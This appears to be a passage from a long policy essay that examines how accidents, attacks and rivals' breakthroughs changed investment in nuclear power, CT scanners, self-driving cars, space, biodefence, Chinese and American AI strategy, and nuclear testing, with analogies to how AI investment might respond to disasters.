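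By 2019, 51 reactors were under construction, only three of them in Western and Central Europe and two in the United States. Cost may help explain this pattern, along with public fear in democracies. Makarin and colleagues report that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. The estimate for two reactors in Georgia, the first new ones in the United States for decades, rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. A utility facing those prices might have declined to build even if the Fukushima accident had never happened.

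Distance from an accident doesn't explain the differences either. According to a Kennan Institute blog, countries close to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory than some further away. Ukraine, which had fewer alternatives, gets more than half of its electricity from nuclear power.

Public support for nuclear energy fell quickly after these accidents, while regulation was slower to change and slower to relax. In Finland, the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy dropped from 35% to 22% just after Chernobyl. In the United States, support was 62% the year before Fukushima and 44% in 2016, although much else had happened in between. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more rules and stricter enforcement after 1979, until a Republican Congress challenged them in the 1990s. Loosening the rules didn't bring back construction. *Nuclear Power in the USA*, by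 the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, lists no new American construction starts between 1977 and 2013 and attributes this largely to cheaper gas and the industry's record of delays.

*40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) describes governments turning back to nuclear power four decades after its worst accident. Demand from AI data centres is another reason for the renewed interest, including at Three Mile Island. The accident there destroyed one of the plant's two reactors. According to Physics Today, the other restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, when low gas prices and weak growth in electricity demand were closing American plants. In September 2024 its owner, Constellation Energy, announced that it would restart the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centres. Since the accident was part of the plant's history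 in both 2019 and 2024, the decision to reopen seems to reflect the buyer's changed need for electricity.

### Medical scanners: more safety, fewer scans

Nuclear accidents made people doubt whether to build reactors at all. An accident with medical scanners had a different effect, which researchers can measure more clearly.

In October 2009, the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during computed tomography (CT) brain scans, which combine X-rays from many angles into a detailed picture. Another California hospital had scanned a two-year-old boy for 68 minutes in a procedure that normally takes a few. The *New York Times* ran a series of investigations, Congress held a hearing, and patients sued both Cedars-Sinai and the scanner's manufacturer, GE Healthcare. By October 2010, the Food and Drug Administration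 (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, knew of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals.

The manufacturers had broken no rules. Cedars-Sinai had changed a scanner's settings to get better pictures of blood flow, and the FDA concluded that the machines were safe if hospitals followed the instructions. Public concern still spread to the whole category of devices.

Galasso and Luo used patents to see how the makers responded. The American patent office sorts patents for radiation diagnostic devices into 140 narrow subclasses. Eight cover ways of limiting radiation or detecting malfunctions, and the rest cover other features of the same devices. Galasso and Luo compared the eight safety subclasses with the others from 2005 to 2015. A recession or a change in hospital budgets should affect both groups, so if only safety patents rise after 2009, the overdoses are a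 likely cause.

Before 2010, the average safety subclass had 1.29 fewer patents a year than the average comparison subclass. From 2010 on, the comparison subclasses averaged 2.92 patents a year. If the gap had stayed the same, the safety subclasses would have averaged 1.63 (2.92 − 1.29). They averaged about 3.4, roughly 110% more than that.

Safety patenting dipped slightly in 2009 and 2010, and the increase became statistically significant only in 2013. Galasso and Luo suggest that companies may have waited for the FDA's findings before deciding what to develop. A researcher whose data ended in 2010 could have reported that the scandal slightly discouraged innovation.

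Most of the doubling in safety patents was additional innovation, not the result of companies moving engineers away from other work. Such switching would have reduced patents in the comparison group and so exaggerated the increase, but patents in that group stayed roughly level. Galasso and Luo then repeated the analysis with technologies that compete less for the same engineers, including ultrasound devices and medical implants, and left out companies that worked in both fields. The smallest of these estimates is 31% below the original one, so switching accounted for at most 31% of the measured increase.

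New products followed the same pattern. Companies filed about 30% more FDA applications for radiation-emitting scanners than expected from the trend in other devices. Nearly all the increase came from applications whose summaries mentioned radiation dose.

Some of the new technology was simple, such as an alert that warns the operator of a high dose. Companies also revived a long-neglected method of reconstructing images, which allowed much lower doses but at first made scans slower and some aspects of the pictures worse. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that before the scandal, manufacturers had treated radiation as secondary to helping doctors see more. The large manufacturers did particularly well at turning the new safety methods into products, so the scandal may have strengthened the companies that already dominated the market.

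The number of high-radiation procedures for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, fell sharply after 2010, but hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. A hospital that is worried about radiation has a reason to use its old machine less and to buy a safer one. Equipment sales can therefore rise while use of the technology falls, and a measure of investment based on sales would not reflect the public's caution.

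Patents are only an indirect measure of spending, and eight subclasses are a small sample. Still, this is the clearest case of an accident that raised safety investment without an obvious fall in capability investment. It happened because hospitals would pay for safety, so manufacturers could sell the improvement, much as Christiano expects AI companies to sell systems that no longer embezzle.

An earlier study by Galasso and Luo found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply when the legal risk to polymer suppliers rose suddenly. Implant makers depended on a few large chemical companies for these polymers, and Galasso and Luo argue that the suppliers restricted sales to the riskiest markets. A company that sells to many industries loses little revenue by abandoning one of them, and it has little reason to spend money on making that industry's products safer.

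### Self-driving cars after Uber and Cruise

Self-driving cars have the longest record of public accidents of any part of the AI industry. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber immediately stopped testing on public roads, as did other companies, including Toyota (Galasso and Luo), so the crash briefly affected testing across the industry.

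The crash didn't stop investment in self-driving cars, even at Uber. In April 2019, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and an investment fund run by SoftBank agreed to put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit, although Toyota had paused its own tests because of the crash. In December 2020, Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and agreed to invest $400 million in the buyer. By then the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business, and the company was cutting losses. The crash may have weakened the programme, but the sale came two and a half years later, after the $1 billion investment. The engineers and some of Uber's money also stayed in the industry.

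The 2023 injury in San Francisco had much more serious consequences for the company involved, Cruise. General Motors (GM) had bought the start-up in 2016 for at least $1 billion, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. At its height, Cruise ran robotaxis, or driverless taxis, in four American cities. Then a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, and a Cruise car dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and regulators accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging fully. Cruise then paused its service.

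In January 2024 GM announced a cut of about $1 billion in that year's spending on Cruise, as Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports. In June it put in another $850 million. Mathews (2024) recalls that GM's executives insisted for more than a year that the robotaxis would soon return. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding them. Anyone who had measured the accident's effect in the summer of 2024 would have found that GM had reduced its budget but was still committed to the project.

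GM blamed the time and money the business would need and an increasingly competitive market, not the accident. Cruise had lost $3.48 billion in 2023 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*), so GM had a good reason to leave even without the accident.

However, KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* linked the decision to the collision and the lost permits. The two explanations are compatible, because a year without customers does the most harm to a company that is already losing billions, particularly while its competitors keep driving and collecting data.

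The size of GM's loss depends on what one counts. GM's finance chief, quoted by CleanTechnica (2024), spoke of "the $10 billion we've already invested". Silicon UK, drawing on company filings, puts GM's investment at $2.4 billion and Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion. Estimates of how much investment the accident ended could therefore vary by a factor of four, apart from any uncertainty about causes.

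Part of GM's apparent cut was also a move from one kind of AI investment to another. GM merged Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver-assistance systems, and its finance chief said that more advanced automation in privately owned cars was a better use of the capital.

Cruise's rivals kept attracting money. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a $5.6 billion funding round in October 2024, a year after the San Francisco injury and about six weeks before GM gave up. Tesla also kept developing self-driving cars. But Honda, which had invested in Cruise and depended on it, had to reassess a driverless taxi service that it had planned to launch in Japan in early 2026.

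The accident looks like it affected one company rather than the whole industry. Waymo's funding round is some evidence that investors still had faith in driverless cars, since they would have had little reason to contribute if the accident had convinced them that the cars were too dangerous to sell. But one round can't show that Waymo raised more than it would have without the accident.

### Why some accidents spread

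The cases differ in ways that could explain why some accidents affected a whole industry and others mainly one company.

| Case | Alternatives | Who got the blame | What regulators could do | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Coal, later gas | One plant, then the industry | Change the rules for every reactor | More cancellations; orders had already collapsed |
| Chernobyl | Coal and gas, in some countries | Soviet operators and design, but also reactors in general | Delay or stop plants under construction | Slower growth, mainly in democracies |
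| CT overdoses | Few for many patients | Hospitals and scanners in general | Review each new device | More safety innovation, other innovation stable |
| Cruise | Human drivers and rival robotaxis | Cruise | Suspend one company's permits | GM left; Waymo raised money |

The available alternatives help explain why accidents affected reactors and scanners differently. Coal plants can supply the same electricity as reactors, so a utility could abandon reactors without losing its customers. Hospitals couldn't replace CT so easily. Magnetic resonance imaging uses no X-rays, but it takes 30 minutes to an hour, while a CT scan can take seconds, and it is usually unsuitable for patients with pacemakers or metal implants. Hospitals therefore wanted safer CT scanners. The closest alternative to a Cruise robotaxi was another company's robotaxi, which helps explain why an accident at Cruise didn't have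 to reduce demand for the technology.

These cases fit poorly with lc's expectation that a clear culprit would bring down AI research as a whole. Cruise was clearly to blame, which seems to have protected its competitors, who could say that their cars and their dealings with regulators were different. The CT overdoses had a less clear-cut cause and affected every manufacturer. But a clear culprit doesn't always protect the others. After Chernobyl, Western utilities could point to a Soviet design with known flaws, yet many people still feared Western reactors. Chernobyl was a catastrophe, while the Cruise accident injured one person, and neither case rules out lc's prediction for an AI disaster that kills millions.

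Regulators also have to decide how widely to apply their response. California could suspend one company's permits and leave the others on the road. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear regulator changed requirements even for plants whose owners had done nothing wrong. An AI regulator that could only fine or suspend individual developers would probably affect those firms rather than the whole industry, and competitors might welcome this. Rules for every developer could slow the industry, although the scanner case suggests they could also create a market for safety. The scanner makers' trade association published a standard for dose alerts within about a year of the first reports.

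These cases are least useful for judging the effect of foreign rivalry. American utilities didn't have to worry that France would take their customers if they cancelled a reactor, and foreign scanner makers such as Toshiba needed the same FDA approval as GE. The pattern looks different where governments have sometimes treated nuclear power as a source of international influence. Chernobyl happened in the Soviet Union, yet Russia later supported its nuclear industry heavily and became the world's leading exporter of reactors. The renewed interest in nuclear power in 2026 also coincided with a war. When a government sees a technology as a matter of national security, fear of depending on other countries may affect its budget more than the memory of an accident.

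## Security programmes after attacks and rivals' breakthroughs

An attack or a rival's breakthrough shows people what a technology can do for someone else, while an accident shows them how it can fail. Bensinger feared that the first kind of lesson would draw more money into AI. Four attacks or breakthroughs preceded heavy spending: the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, the anthrax letters of 2001, the victories of the Go-playing program AlphaGo in 2016 and 2017, and the release of a cheap and capable model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025.

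It is hard to tell whether each event caused the spending or justified plans that people had already made. The existence of an older plan doesn't settle this, because a crisis may be what finally gets the plan funded. The intentions of the people who controlled the money just before the event are better evidence. The event probably mattered if they had been refusing to fund the plan and then agreed, but it did little more than justify the spending if they had already approved it.

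### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. The launch shocked the American public, but Ryan and Keeley show in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that it did not surprise President Dwight Eisenhower's administration. Intelligence analysts had estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it before the end of that year.

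Their article appeared in the CIA's own journal. Vince Houghton, an intelligence historian interviewed for Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), was somewhat sceptical of the agency's version because such documents can serve to protect the people who wrote them. But both estimates date from before the launch, so they can't have been written to excuse a failure to foresee it.

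Eisenhower had decided not to hurry. In 1955 his administration chose the navy's Vanguard project to launch an American satellite, although two stages of its rocket were unfinished. The army could have been ready about a year earlier with its existing Redstone rocket, but Vanguard offered better scientific instruments and looked less military. Eisenhower also wanted to establish "freedom of space", the principle that a satellite may pass over any country, before the United States began launching spy satellites. Some of his advisers thought he was underrating the prestige at stake. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, called launching a satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose" in a memo of May 1955.

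Six days after the launch, Eisenhower met his senior officials. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles said the Soviets had been "very helpful", since their satellite had flown over practically every nation without a protest. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, worried about drawing the whole scientific community into a race with the Russians. Arthur Larson, another official, asked whether the United States should plan to achieve some of the next breakthroughs first, such as a manned satellite or a trip to the Moon. Eisenhower answered that the country couldn't set up a vast programme of basic research and try to outdo the Russians in every part of it. He told those who would have to face Congress and the press to say that the United States had a good plan and would stick to it.

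In February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which at first took charge of military space projects. Congress created a civilian space agency, NASA, that summer, and in September it passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for science, mathematics and foreign-language teaching. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, rose from about $40 million in fiscal 1958 to about $134 million in fiscal 1959.

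Unlike Eisenhower, Congress and the press concluded that a country that could put a satellite into orbit might soon be able to land a nuclear warhead on an American city, and people began to talk of a "missile gap". Within two days of Sputnik's launch, the *New York Times* reported congressmen's complaints about cuts in missile spending. On 9 October Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but few people believed him. His adviser James Killian later said the reactions differed because the president had seen years of intelligence reports, while the public had no idea how much rocketry its own government was developing. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal*, Eisenhower seems to have expected Sputnik but not the public's misperception.

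This demonstration effect worked mainly on people without access to secrets. The administration learned something too, since Quarles admitted that Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than the Americans had thought. But Congress and the voters had much more to learn, and Eisenhower couldn't reassure them without revealing what he knew and how he knew it. Governments and AI companies also keep their most advanced systems secret, so a rival's public display could mislead voters and legislators in the same way.

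Some of the spending that people associate with Sputnik began before the launch. Vanguard dated from 1955, and Eisenhower told the council that the country had made an all-out effort on ballistic missiles since an earlier report by Killian's committee. NASA opened in October 1958 by absorbing an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees and a budget of roughly $100 million, so its first budget was partly existing funding. In a history of its origins, NASA attributes its creation to fears after Sputnik but says that cautious policies from the early 1950s also shaped it. Its annual budget passed $5 billion in the mid-1960s, largely because of the Moon programme, which President Kennedy proposed in 1961 after the Soviets put the first man into space.

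Sputnik was also one of a series of events. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, described it to the council as part of a trilogy with a Soviet missile test and a hydrogen bomb test. A second, heavier Sputnik followed in November, and in December the first full Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of reporters. The spending decisions of 1958 were a response to all of these events, which fits the research that DeLeo and colleagues cite on accumulated disasters.

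Even so, Sputnik is good evidence that a rival's display can cause investment. The minutes of 10 October show that the president still wanted to keep to his plan after hearing the news, but within a year the United States had departed from it. Some people had wanted a bigger programme since at least 1954, but they had been losing the argument.

### The anthrax letters

A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the American post. *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002) counts 22 cases and five deaths. The letters did far less direct harm than the hijacked planes, but they showed that one person with the right material could use a disease as a weapon.

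Spending on civilian biodefence (protecting the public from deliberately spread disease) then increased about tenfold. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* reports that the federal biodefence budget became nearly 11 times larger in the thirteen years after the attacks. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, put the 2014 budget request at $6.69 billion, which implies a little over $600 million in 2001. Figures from the Federation of American Scientists, which cover a somewhat different set of programmes, show rapid growth until 2004 and then steady spending of about $6.5 billion a year.

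The table gives Sell and Watson's totals. One column leaves out Project BioShield because its funding came in a few large lumps. Congress set up the programme in 2004 to buy vaccines and drugs against biological and other unconventional weapons. The last column includes BioShield but counts only programmes whose sole purpose is biodefence.

| Fiscal year ($ billion) | Total | Without BioShield | Solely biodefence |
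|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–05 together | 24.37 | 20.98 | 6.36 |
| 2006 | 5.84 | 5.84 | 0.67 |
| 2007 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 0.65 |
| 2008 | 5.46 | 5.46 | 0.61 |
| 2009 | 8.18 | 6.00 | 2.78 |
| 2010 | 5.65 | 5.65 | 0.44 |
| 2011 | 5.73 | 5.73 | 0.56 |
| 2012 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 0.48 |
| 2013 (estimate) | 5.86 | 5.86 | 0.52 |
| 2014 (request) | 6.69 | 6.44 | 0.84 |

The total rises by 50% in 2009, but by only 10% without BioShield. Congress had approved the BioShield money in 2004 and allowed the government to spend it over several years, so that part of the increase does not reflect the threat or the politics of 2009.

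The last column gives reason to doubt that all the money was for defence against attacks. Of the $78.8 billion over the whole period, only $13.9 billion went to programmes devoted solely to biodefence. The rest paid for work with several purposes, such as research on how infections cause disease or help for hospitals preparing for any kind of emergency. Sell and Watson count the full cost of these programmes, though some might have been funded anyway under another name. Once biodefence was popular with Congress, agencies also had a reason to put the word in their project descriptions. The eleven-fold increase is therefore probably an upper limit on how much extra work was funded because of the attacks.

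We also can't separate the letters' effect on the increase from that of the hijackings a few weeks earlier. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, trace sixteen years of bipartisan support to the two attacks together. Other countries, which saw the same news but were not the target, offer a rough comparison. Many wealthy governments followed the American example, according to *Anthrax revisited*, but with budgets orders of magnitude smaller. Differences in wealth can't account for a gap that large, so being the target seems to have mattered a great deal.

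The money also built laboratories. Researchers handle the most dangerous pathogens in high-containment laboratories, which biologists grade by biosafety level, with level 4 the strictest. The number of these laboratories in the United States, and of people with access to dangerous agents, grew considerably after 2001. Sell and Watson record about $188 million to build one new biodefence centre, and the 2014 request was higher mainly because of another new building, for research on animal diseases. *A Descriptive Analysis* counts well over 50 level-4 laboratories worldwide, in use or under construction, and notes that each experiment creates an opportunity for accidents, sabotage or theft.

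In August 2008 the FBI announced that the anthrax had come from the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines there, had sent the letters. By the government's account, a biodefence researcher had therefore carried out the attack that led the country to train and equip many more such researchers. Ivins had killed himself shortly before the announcement, so no court tested the case, and in 2011 a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

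Spending barely changed in response. Without BioShield, it was $5.46 billion in 2008 and $5.65 billion in 2010. This was partly because the programmes had existed for years by 2008 and had staff, buildings and contractors. The letters carried Islamist slogans and arrived just after September 11, so many people had first assumed that foreign terrorists sent them.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. Investigators knew early on that the anthrax belonged to a strain common in American laboratories, and in 2002 the attorney general publicly named another former Fort Detrick scientist, later exonerated, as a "person of interest". Congress still created BioShield two years later, because the suspicion that an insider was responsible didn't make the letters any less frightening. Powdered anthrax sent through the post had killed people, the next sender might be a terrorist group, and a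 vaccine would work equally well whether the attacker was an insider or a terrorist.

People who blame an insider also tend to want laboratories to choose their staff more carefully. *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents*, a 2026 review, describes the attack as a suspected insider crime and recommends background checks, training and codes of conduct. Such checks may not offset growth in the number of insiders. If twice as many people handle anthrax, each has to be half as likely to misuse it for the overall danger to stay the same.

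Supporters of the programmes reply that the money bought real protection. According to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, BioShield added 11 new products to the national emergency stockpile, and the government acquired tens of millions of doses. Sell and Watson put spending on BioWatch, a network that tests the air for dangerous germs, at nearly $750 million from 2007 to 2014. Many of the programmes had several purposes, so hospitals and health departments could also use them in natural epidemics.

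It is hard to judge how much protection this provided, since no similar attack has tested it. Regulators approved three antitoxins, drugs that neutralise the poisons anthrax bacteria produce, but *Questionable Efficacy of Therapeutic Antibodies in the Treatment of Anthrax* gives reasons to doubt how well they work. In 2001, six of the 11 patients who had inhaled the spores survived with only antibiotics and supportive care, which was the best survival rate on record.

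Funding for preparedness that helps in any emergency held up less well than the total budget. The 2014 request for hospital preparedness was 46% below its 2006 level, and the request for state and local preparedness was 30% below its 2002 level. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that less than 2% of federal bioweapons-related funding between 2001 and 2008 went to preventing anyone from acquiring biological weapons.

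The attacks of 2001 did more to cause this spending than any earlier plan, since the biodefence programmes that existed before them were a tenth of the size. It is less clear whether the spending counts as investment in safety or in capability, because scientists often have to grow a pathogen to study how to defend against it. AI systems that find security holes raise the same problem. The anthrax case suggests that a government can keep funding such work even after concluding that one of its own experts was the attacker.

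### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, or cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who made the connection famous, wrote in an essay for the Asia Society that from his office in Beijing's technology district, AlphaGo's victories looked like China's "Sputnik Moment" for AI. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians, according to AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*. The newspaper didn't name the professors, and advisers who wanted money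 for AI had a reason to describe AlphaGo as a national emergency, but the two were in a position to know.

The sequence of events is more complicated than the story suggests.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | State Council issues "Internet Plus" guidance on combining the internet with other industries |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Robotics plan for 2016–20 |
| May 2016 | Three-year AI plan under "Internet Plus" |
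| July 2016 | List of 15 scientific "megaprojects", without AI |
| September 2016 | Experts begin drafting a long-term AI strategy for 2030 |
| February 2017 | "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" becomes the 16th megaproject |
| March 2017 | AI appears in the premier's annual report for the first time |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo defeats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | State Council publishes the national AI plan |

The match against Ke Jie can't have prompted the plan, although Lee notes that the government published it less than two months after the last game. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) reports that at a meeting on 1 September 2016, an expert committee was already discussing a strategy for leadership in AI by 2030, which the Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned. At most, the match drew more attention to a nearly finished document.

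The match against Lee Sedol is a more plausible cause, since it came before most of the steps in the table. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, calls it a turning point but rejects the idea that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 document. The *“Internet Plus” and AI Three-Year Implementation Plan*, which aimed for an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan by 2018, came out only two months after the match, but its opening lines present it as a way of carrying out the 2015 guidance. A plan that several ministries must agree on usually takes longer than two months to write, so AlphaGo probably affected the plan’s reception more than its contents.

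The megaprojects are better evidence of a change in priorities, because megaproject status brings substantial funding. AI was not on the list in July 2016, four months after the Lee Sedol match, but was added in February 2017. AlphaGo may have prompted the addition, with a delay while advisers made their case. But the Obama administration also published an AI strategy in October 2016, and Ding finds that Chinese officials used American strategy as a reference point for their own. If they were responding to that strategy, it mattered at least as much as AlphaGo.

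Another explanation for China's AI plan is bureaucratic interest. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argue that a science ministry with declining influence drove the plan and tied AI to nearly every programme it ran. In the same brief, Rogier Creemers describes the plan as a product of Chinese central planning and "not a moonshot". Its many goals included military use and cheaper healthcare for an ageing population. If Triolo and Webster are right, AlphaGo would have been useful to officials who already needed to show that their ministry mattered.

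The effect is even harder to find in spending. The plan's headline figures, such as 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) from core AI businesses by 2030, are targets for the industry's output, not for government spending. Lee writes that venture capitalists had responded to the plan by the end of 2017, a year in which Chinese companies received 48% of the world's venture funding for AI, but more than half of that year had passed before the plan appeared. The boom also began before the plan. Ding cites figures showing that more AI companies started in China, and raised more money, from 2014 to 2016 than in all earlier years combined. Chinese technology giants had invested heavily well before the government set any targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

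AlphaGo therefore probably sped up and enlarged a programme that China would have had in some form anyway. Unlike Eisenhower in 1957, Chinese leaders had not been resisting pressure to spend more. The plan also promised laws, ethical norms and supervision to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", an unusual response to a display of a rival's ability. However, *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists the ethics debate among the elements missing from Chinese policy until the end of 2018, although Ding found that researchers and companies had begun a substantive discussion.

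### The DeepSeek shock

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American models on reasoning tasks and that the company said had needed far less computing power. By 27 January DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and investors sold technology shares. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, lost $593 billion in market value that day, a record one-day loss for any company (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*).

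The fall in market value reflected lower expectations of Nvidia's earnings and took no money out of any AI project that day. It would have reduced investment only if Nvidia's customers had bought fewer chips. Investors had good reason to expect this, since a company that can train a good model cheaply needs less equipment. DeepSeek was unusual for a rival's breakthrough because it suggested that American companies might be spending too much, whereas Sputnik had suggested that the United States was spending too little.

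Microsoft and Meta did not cut their spending plans after the crash. Microsoft had said in early January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year, and three days before the crash Meta had announced capital spending of $60–65 billion for 2025. On 4 February Alphabet announced capital spending of about $75 billion for 2025, up from roughly $53 billion the year before.

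Cheaper AI can increase total spending if usage rises by more than enough to offset the lower price. Suppose a task costs $1 in computing and customers run a billion such tasks a year. If the cost falls to 10 cents and they run 20 billion, spending doubles to $2 billion. AI executives made this argument after the crash. They also had a competitive reason to keep spending, because a company that believes a rival is catching up will be reluctant to give up its advantage in chips.

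The evidence is strong against the claim that the DeepSeek shock would shrink data-centre budgets, which rose even though Nvidia's share price fell. It does not show that DeepSeek raised American investment, because Microsoft and Meta had made their plans before the shock and Alphabet's increase continued a steep rise that had begun earlier.

American policy followed a similar course. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" on the day of the crash, and in July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, summarises its more than 90 recommendations as concentrating on faster innovation, more infrastructure and international leadership. Trump had ordered officials to write the plan on 23 January, four days before the crash, and his order already described its aim as American dominance in AI. So although the plan's title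 sounds like an answer to DeepSeek, the administration had already chosen this policy, and DeepSeek gave it a vivid example to use in defending that choice.

The shock did less to settle disputes within that policy. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Supporters could say that DeepSeek showed how small the American lead was and how much the country needed to protect it, while opponents could say that a Chinese company had just succeeded despite the restrictions.

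China, where the breakthrough had occurred, also drew on an older policy model. Its AI+ plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan traces the plan's formula of combining a technology with one sector after another to the Internet Plus plan of 2015, which predates both DeepSeek and AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol.

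## Weapons and pathogen research after accidents and near misses

Governments also run dangerous programmes that sometimes harm staff, citizens or foreign bystanders. An accident gives officials a reason to cut such a programme, but they may still want it because a rival is unlikely to stop its own in response.

After an accident or near miss, a government can change how it runs a programme or change the programme's size. A government that stops flying armed bombers over other countries has changed how it runs the programme, but the programme has shrunk only if the government ends up with fewer weapons. Budgets for secret programmes are hard to find, so counts of tests, missiles and research projects are often the best substitute for spending data.

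### Castle Bravo and the move underground

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. Fallout, the radioactive debris from the explosion, came down on the 82 inhabitants of Rongelap Atoll and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23. The whole crew suffered radiation sickness, and the chief radio operator died in September.

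American officials quickly organised a medical study of the islanders and classified it as secret. They couldn't keep what happened to the *Lucky Dragon* secret, because it sailed home to Japan. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against hydrogen bombs, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The accident fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event well, because it was sudden, had identifiable victims and left no doubt about the cause.

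Testing nevertheless increased. The table uses figures from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. "Open" tests are those in the atmosphere or, in a few cases, under water.

| Year | US open | US underground | Soviet open | Soviet underground | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| 1954 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| 1955 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| 1956 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 33 |
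| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 55 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 | 71 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 | 178 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 | 60 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 | 58 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 | 76 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 | 64 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 | 79 |

In 1958, four years after the Castle Bravo accident, the nuclear powers carried out about seven times as many tests as in 1954. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed a moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961, but it mostly postponed Soviet tests. The Soviet Union carried out 138 tests from 1959 to 1962, an average of 34.5 a year, compared with 34 in 1958. A study of only 1959 and 1960 would therefore have overstated the effect of protests against testing.

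The same three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, more than nine years after the accident. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had wanted to ban all tests, but instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore asked for inspections on Soviet territory, which Soviet leaders regarded as a cover for spying. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests.

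The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and tested only underground after that year. But about two-thirds of all American tests (683 of 1,030) came after 1963, as did 494 of the 715 Soviet tests. The United States averaged 45 underground tests a year from 1964 to 1970, almost double its average for all tests from 1951 to 1958. France and China, which did not sign the treaty, carried out another 69 tests in the atmosphere.

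The treaty may still have kept testing below its earlier trend. The number of tests worldwide more than tripled between 1956 and 1958, and it never returned to its 1962 peak. But that peak included tests delayed by the moratorium, so it overstates how fast testing was growing.

The treaty also created a need for new investment. The existing underground site in Nevada was unsuitable for the largest bombs, so in late 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, added Pahute Mesa, where engineers could drill more than 1,300 metres down. To win over the military and the Senate, President Kennedy promised to carry out an ambitious programme of underground tests, keep supporting the weapons laboratories, and stay ready to resume atmospheric testing.

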